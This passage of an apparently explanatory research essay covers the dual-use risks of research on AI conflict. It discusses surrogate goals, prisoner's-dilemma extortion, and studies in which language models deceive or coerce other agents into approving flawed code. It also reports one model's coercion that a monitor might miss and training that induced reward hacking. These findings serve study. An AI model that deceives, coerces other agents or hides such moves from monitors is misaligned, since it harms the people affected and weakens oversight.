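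The Target is also strongly tempted to cheat. It loses nothing by refusing a threat against the surrogate goal but loses 5 by giving in, so it would like its representative to refuse every time. If the Threatener expects this, it will go back to threatening the Target's real goal.

In 2021 the computer scientist Vojta Kovařík developed this problem into an objection, arguing that surrogate goals work fully as intended only if people behave in other situations as though nobody had invented them. In one example, bandits rob caravans, and the caravans promise to treat demands from bandits with toy weapons exactly like demands from bandits with real ones. Against toy weapons, a caravan earns 4 if it gives in and 9 if it resists. Against real weapons, it earns 3 if it gives in and loses 2 if it resists. Always resisting is therefore the better policy when more than half of the bandits carry toys.

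If toy weapons become common, merchants will start sending caravans that are more stubborn. This may happen even if no merchant intends it, since stubborn merchants would make more money and gradually replace the others. If the bandits then return to real weapons, the caravans will resist and people will get hurt.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the caravans should instead commit to resisting only as often as they would have if every weapon were real, and that bandits should switch to toys only for caravans that have done so. Kovařík agreed that this would solve the problem, but did not know how anyone could make that commitment. Merchants would have to work out what they would have done in a world without surrogate goals, which might have had a very different history.

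Oesterheld said he already knew about the problem and thought it manageable in some settings. For example, two people in a dispute could each send a lawyer, paid according to how well the lawyer does in a version of the dispute where the threats are harmless. A client might beg the lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would have a financial reason not to listen. Oesterheld admitted that clients might instead hire more aggressive lawyers, and Kovařík suspected that people are better at picking such lawyers than they realise.

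Neither of them concluded that the research was useless. Kovařík expected surrogate goals to work in some settings and fail in others, and thought they might suit AI systems better than people, because AI systems may be more transparent and better at making commitments. Another participant in the discussion raised a concern much like Clifton's in section 2.5, that researchers might need to make certain binding commitments before studying some topics in game theory, because they could otherwise lose a commitment race.

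### Safe Pareto improvements

CLR's current agenda generalises surrogate goals to safe Pareto improvements, which leave no party worse off. DiGiovanni gives an example in which two AI systems negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50 percent share, while the other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. The demands are incompatible, so the device goes off. Under a safe Pareto improvement, both systems make the same demands but agree to fight for control without the device if those demands clash, which makes the resulting conflict much less destructive.

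DiGiovanni presents this as part of an effort to promote "differential progress on cooperative commitments". Unlike many other ways of reducing conflict, the approach does not require the two systems to agree on what would be fair. It benefits aggressive agents as well as peaceful ones, so both have some reason to accept it.

It is less certain that they would accept it in practice. A more recent CLR post describes three obstacles. An agent may fear that the other side will demand more once conflict is less damaging. It may refuse in order to look aggressive. Or the agents may each insist on a different improvement, which recreates the bargaining problem they were trying to avoid.

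The fear of higher demands is a version of Kovařík's objection, and DiGiovanni treats it as an open question. One safeguard is to require each agent to demand the same amount whether or not the other side takes part. But an agent could meet this requirement by demanding 60 percent in both cases, even if it would have demanded only 50 percent had it known in advance that the other side would not take part. DiGiovanni is considering a stricter condition that would rule this out, and cites Kovařík as a precedent for it. CLR has not yet established whether the stricter condition is necessary.

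Theoretical work has made some progress. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, identified conditions under which every agent would choose to take part in a safe Pareto improvement, and would do at least as well as if it had given the others everything they demanded. One condition is that each agent can verify exactly how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments. This raises the dual-use problem again, since an extortionist could presumably use the same kind of verification to prove that its threat was sincere. DiGiovanni plans to study whether some safe Pareto improvements can work without this verification. For instance, an agent with a surrogate goal might only need to show others that its goals had changed.

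CLR is also choosing which of its tools to share. It is building a benchmark to measure how well AI models can do research on safe Pareto improvements, so that it can hand more of the work to them. AI companies could also use it to train their models, which might improve the models' conceptual reasoning in general, including for harmful purposes. DiGiovanni writes that CLR takes this dual-use concern seriously and plans by default to keep the benchmark internal.

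## What the evidence shows on the disputed points

### Cold War strategy

Clifton's warning about idealized models rests on one historical source, *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), by the journalist Fred Kaplan. The book is about the civilians who shaped American nuclear strategy, many of them at the RAND Corporation, a think tank funded mainly by the Air Force. Kaplan called them "rational analysts", in a passage that *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) quotes, and said they were trying to impose a rational order on nuclear war. Li (2016), in a student thesis, says Kaplan criticised them for relying too much on quantitative analysis when they had very little data. Li thinks this is unfair to at least one of them, William Kaufmann, who served under seven secretaries of defense and was realistic about what nuclear strategy could do.

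The most concrete accusation of harm concerns Vietnam. Thomas Schelling, an economist who spent time at RAND, argued that war is a violent form of bargaining, in which a state can inflict some pain and threaten more until its opponent gives way. This amounts to a compellent threat carried out in stages. Kaplan wrote in a 2005 article, excerpted by History News Network, that President Lyndon Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, adopted this idea in 1964 when they wanted to step up military action against North Vietnam.

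Sent (2006) reports in *Some Like it Cold* that John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, asked his friend Schelling what kind of bombing would send North Vietnam the right signal. Schelling struggled to find a plausible answer, but thought the bombing should last no more than a few weeks. The campaign began in March 1965 and lasted more than three and a half years. Johnson ended it once he was convinced that airpower could not win the war.

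If Schelling's theory led to the bombing, the bombing is a good example of the harm that naive use of a model can do. It does not support Clifton's other worry, that research could make threats more effective, because this threat failed. It is also unclear how much the theory influenced the bombing. According to Sent, the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, asked McNaughton and Schelling for a gradual strategy because he feared repeating mistakes from the Korean War. Officials with that fear might have chosen gradual bombing without the theory, and they did not follow Schelling's advice to stop after a few weeks.

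Officials also had research that projected the bombing would fail. It came from the Sigma war games, in which Bundy and other senior figures played out a deeper American involvement in Southeast Asia. According to the Hoover Institution, there is little evidence that the games influenced policy. Officials may simply have used the research that suited them.

Formal game theory seems to have had less influence than its reputation suggests. Schelling used hardly any mathematics. Weintraub (2016) reviews two histories of the period in *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality* and reports that by the 1960s RAND was mainly interested in systems analysis, while multiplayer game theory had fallen out of favour there. Some of the theory moved into peace research. Anatol Rapoport, who had used game theory in his work at the University of Michigan, came to oppose the strategists who planned for nuclear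 war. Zagare (2017) writes in *Explaining the Long Peace* that applications of game theory to national security almost disappeared from the international relations literature after 1960. Clifton cites Weintraub's review as a starting point for studying how formal research affects real decisions, but the review is a history of ideas and does not measure their effect on any decision.

Schelling also helped to found arms control. He and Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that rivals should aim for stability and reassurance, even if this meant having more of some weapons. The reasoning is that a country whose missiles can survive a surprise attack has less reason to fire first in a crisis. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control*, credits Schelling with the thinking behind two treaties, one limiting missile defences and one banning land-based missiles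 with multiple warheads. Both had collapsed by 2002. Thomas Wright, in the Belfer Center's *Schelling helped stop cold war turning very hot*, suggests that Schelling did more than perhaps any other intellectual to develop reliable ways of calming the Cold War.

Nobody knows what governments would have done without Schelling, which is a problem for Krepon and Wright as well as Kaplan. The Cold War therefore can't show whether the theory did more harm than good. It does suggest that the people who commission advice have a large say in which ideas get used, and that researchers have little control over this once they publish.

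### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Research on extortion offers a narrower test, because a single discovery in 2012 led other researchers to look for defences. The discovery concerned the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

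William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that when the game is repeated many times, one player can fix the ratio between the two players' gains. Their paper was called *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies that Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent*. An extortionist can make sure, for example, that its average gain over the 1 from mutual defection is three times its opponent's gain, whatever the opponent does. It only has to choose the right probability of cooperating after each possible result of the previous round:

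| Previous round | Chance that the extortionist cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortionist cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the opponent always cooperates, the long-run share of rounds in which the extortionist cooperates, *q*, satisfies *q* = (11/13)*q* + (7/26)(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 7/11. The extortionist gets 3 in seven rounds out of eleven and 5 in the other four, an average of about 3.73. The opponent gets 3 in the same seven rounds and nothing in the other four, an average of about 1.91. Their gains over mutual defection are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of three to one.

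If the opponent always defects, it and the extortionist each end up with 1. A player who cares only about its own score therefore does better to give in, even though it would have got 3 with an honest partner. But refusing lowers the extortionist's score by 2.73 and the opponent's by only 0.91, so a known commitment to refuse works here as it does in the threat game. Two extortionists who meet also get only 1 each, because they can't both gain three times as much as the other.

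Other researchers quickly found this weakness. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze showed in 2013 that extortion is unstable in evolving populations because extortionists do badly against each other. Extortionists that can recognise one another are an exception, but Adami and Hintze expected that advantage to be short-lived. In *From Extortion to Generosity, Evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin studied generous strategies, which use the same mathematics in reverse. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and a generous player takes the larger share of any shortfall from that score. If the opponent averages 2.5, a generous player might average 2. Generous players get 3 each when they meet, and in large populations they tend to replace extortionists. In an undergraduate thesis, *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013), Roemheld summed up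 the early evolutionary findings by calling mischief "limited by its own malice", but added that players who only maximize their own payoffs remain open to extortion.

People resist extortion, at least in some conditions. In *Extortion Subdues Human Players but Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski had volunteers play against computer programs. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs, because people refused to cooperate fully with an extortionist even when this lowered their own score. Two later experiments found limits to this resistance. Zhijian Wang and colleagues reported in 2016 that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Lutz Becks and Milinski found in 2019 that extortion persisted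 when the player with the higher score won a bonus. People may therefore resist an AI extortionist less than a human one, and competition could make extortion more attractive.

Software can also discover extortion without being told about it. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Chris Lu and colleagues trained an agent to influence how its opponents learn. It learned the extortion strategy against simple learners, but two such agents cooperated when trained together. In *Multi-agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (2024), Alexander Meulemans and colleagues also found that agents that learned to extort simple learners moved towards cooperation when they faced each other. Xingru Chen and Feng Fu have described "unbending" strategies, against which an extortionist does best by offering a fair split.

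Publication in this case seems to have helped potential targets more than extortionists. It let other researchers find defences within about a year, and Lu's result suggests that secrecy would not have kept the strategy from AI systems for long. But the defences are for a simple game in which the worst an extortionist can do is defect. A population of generous players could recover from some bad rounds, whereas the target of a very large threat might have only one chance to respond. This literature also contains no sign that any real extortionist or target has used the results.

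### Threats between language models

The dispute over selective research is about whether AI systems can become better at cooperating without becoming better at coercion. The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, to develop measures of coercive capabilities and model their risks. The foundation lists the grant as about 640,000 Swedish kronor for 2025 and 2026. Hatz also co-authored a paper reporting what appears to be the first dedicated test of coercion between AI agents, although its acknowledgments do not mention the grant.

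Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had one language model ask another to approve something it should reject, such as code with a security flaw. They told the first model to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with runs in which it made the request without trying to influence the reviewer. For coercion, they gave it tools that could disrupt the reviewer's work or put a named person at risk of reputational or financial harm.

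| Instructed method | Rise in approvals, all runs | Rise in runs where the model used the method as instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 31 points | 36 points |
| Persuasion | 19 points | 18 points |
| Coercion | 6 points | 15 points |

Some of each increase comes from the design, because a model that was trying to exert influence could keep going after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision. The threats may have achieved very little. Kimi K2.6 made threats in 98 percent of its coercion runs and won approval in 18 percent, the same approval rate as Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never made threats. Reviewers that rejected a request after a threat usually identified the coercion and said it had no bearing on their assessment. No reviewer that approved a request gave the threat as a reason, but Smith and colleagues point out that a reviewer might give in to a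 threat and cite the other model's arguments to save face.

Willingness to coerce seems to be separable from other forms of influence, so a developer can apparently produce a model that persuades well but rarely threatens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to take part in 95 percent of its coercion runs. Yet in a test with two AI researchers working side by side, the same model's persuasion raised the rate at which another copy of itself changed its research direction by 62 percentage points.

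That is encouraging, but a model that declines to make threats may still know how to, and its willingness may depend on the situation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland, and all eight language models escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion. One of them, Mistral Large 3, justified coercive moves by the United States in legal and institutional language, which a monitor looking only for lies might miss.

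Smith and colleagues also had pairs of AI assistants negotiate the time of a meeting. The influencing assistant got its preferred time in 54 percent of runs when it used coercion, compared with 3 percent when it negotiated fairly. But 45 percent of the coercion runs ended with no meeting, a worse result for both sides than a compromise. That figure may be too high, because the coercion runs allowed fewer turns. Persuasion led to no meeting in 35 percent of runs, most often because the influencing assistant turned down a compromise. Some of the damage therefore came from stubborn bargaining without threats.

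None of these tests measures the danger Clifton had in mind. Smith and colleagues supplied the tools that made threats credible, so no model had to find a new way to bind itself. They also did not train any model to cooperate better and then check whether its threats had improved. Such an experiment would provide much more evidence about whether differential progress is possible.

### Published text as training data

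Research on conflict could also affect AI systems directly, because developers train them on text from the internet. In a related CAIF-funded project at CLR, Mia Taylor set out to test whether a model that has seen more examples of behaviour consistent with a goal, such as spite, is more likely to acquire that goal during later reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good results. CAIF's grant description gives the project's aims but not its results.

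Studies of other kinds of misbehaviour suggest the worry is reasonable. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents claiming that Anthropic's Claude models often cheat to get a higher score. The documents discussed cheating without demonstrating it, but the models became more likely to flatter users and reason deceptively. Further training with developers' usual methods removed the most severe behaviour, but not every effect.

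In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying the amount of text about AI systems behaving badly or well. Extra text about bad behaviour made the models behave worse. Extra text about good behaviour had a larger effect, cutting the rate of misaligned answers from 45 percent to 9 percent. Later training weakened both effects but did not eliminate them.

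The experiments are weak evidence that CLR's papers make models more likely to extort. Both teams deliberately added large amounts of text, whereas research on AI conflict is a tiny fraction of the internet. The text they added was also about how AI systems behave, which a proof about commitment devices does not describe. Such a proof might add to a model's knowledge of threats without making the model more inclined to use them. A vivid story about a spiteful AI system is closer to what the experiments tested.

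The results also suggest an easy precaution for researchers who need an example of extortion, which is to describe an AI system that resists it, or one that declines to make the threat. Developers could filter the more harmful material from training data, though their models would then have less information about threats they might face.

### Would advanced AI work this out anyway?

Publication matters less if advanced AI systems would soon discover the same things by themselves. Clifton, Samuel Martin and DiGiovanni considered a version of this problem in a 2022 series of posts that includes the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* They identified two conditions that must hold for technical research on conflict to make a difference beyond other work on AI safety.

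One condition is that AGIs would sometimes fight even though fighting destroys resources. This could happen because they want conflict for its own sake, as a spiteful system might, or because they become capable of fighting before they become capable of avoiding it. Better commitments and more disclosure of private information would prevent some conflicts, but they wouldn't stop a system that prefers to fight. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni also thought that rival systems might find these tools too risky to use early in a competition.

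The other condition concerns intent alignment, meaning that an AI system tries to do what its overseers want. Research specific to conflict would be redundant if aligned systems would avoid every conflict their overseers would reject on reflection, and if nothing could be done about misaligned systems. Clifton and his co-authors gave reasons to doubt both assumptions. An aligned system might lock in a bad way of bargaining before anyone understood the consequences. And developers might be able to make a system less spiteful through early changes to its training, even if they failed to align it.

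The series left the possible downsides of making AI systems better at cooperating for others to analyse, but the same reasoning applies to them. If AI systems would make a discovery anyway, publishing it can only change what happens before they do. Suppose a paper on commitment would do 10 units of good by informing potential targets and 8 units of harm by informing extortionists. Each effect counts only to the extent that the group would otherwise have remained ignorant:

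| Chance that targets learn it anyway | Chance that extortionists learn it anyway | Expected good from publishing | Expected harm from publishing | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| 50% | 90% | 5 | 0.8 | +4.2 |
| 90% | 50% | 1 | 4 | −3 |

If extortionists and their targets are equally likely to make a discovery without the research, the good and the harm from publishing it shrink in the same proportion, and whichever was larger remains so. The argument that "they would have found it anyway" then weakens the case for doing the research as much as it weakens the case against it. It favours publication only if extortionists are more likely than their targets to make the discovery independently.

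There is some reason to expect AI systems to discover simple forms of extortion without help from published research. Lu and colleagues trained an agent that found an extortion strategy because it raised the agent's score, and an opponent that had only learned to maximize its own score gave in. Extortion by language models is weaker evidence, since their training data includes decades of writing about threats. AI systems may be less likely to discover more elaborate ideas, such as surrogate goals, on their own. A target has as much reason to look for these defenses as an extortionist has to look for new threats, but only if it knows that it is in danger.

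Timing also matters because some early decisions may be hard to reverse. If developers are about to give an AI system a bargaining policy that it will pass on to its successors, advice that comes a year later is of little use, even if a future system could easily have worked it out. A new way to make threats credible could also do lasting damage in this early period, when the fewest people would know how to respond.
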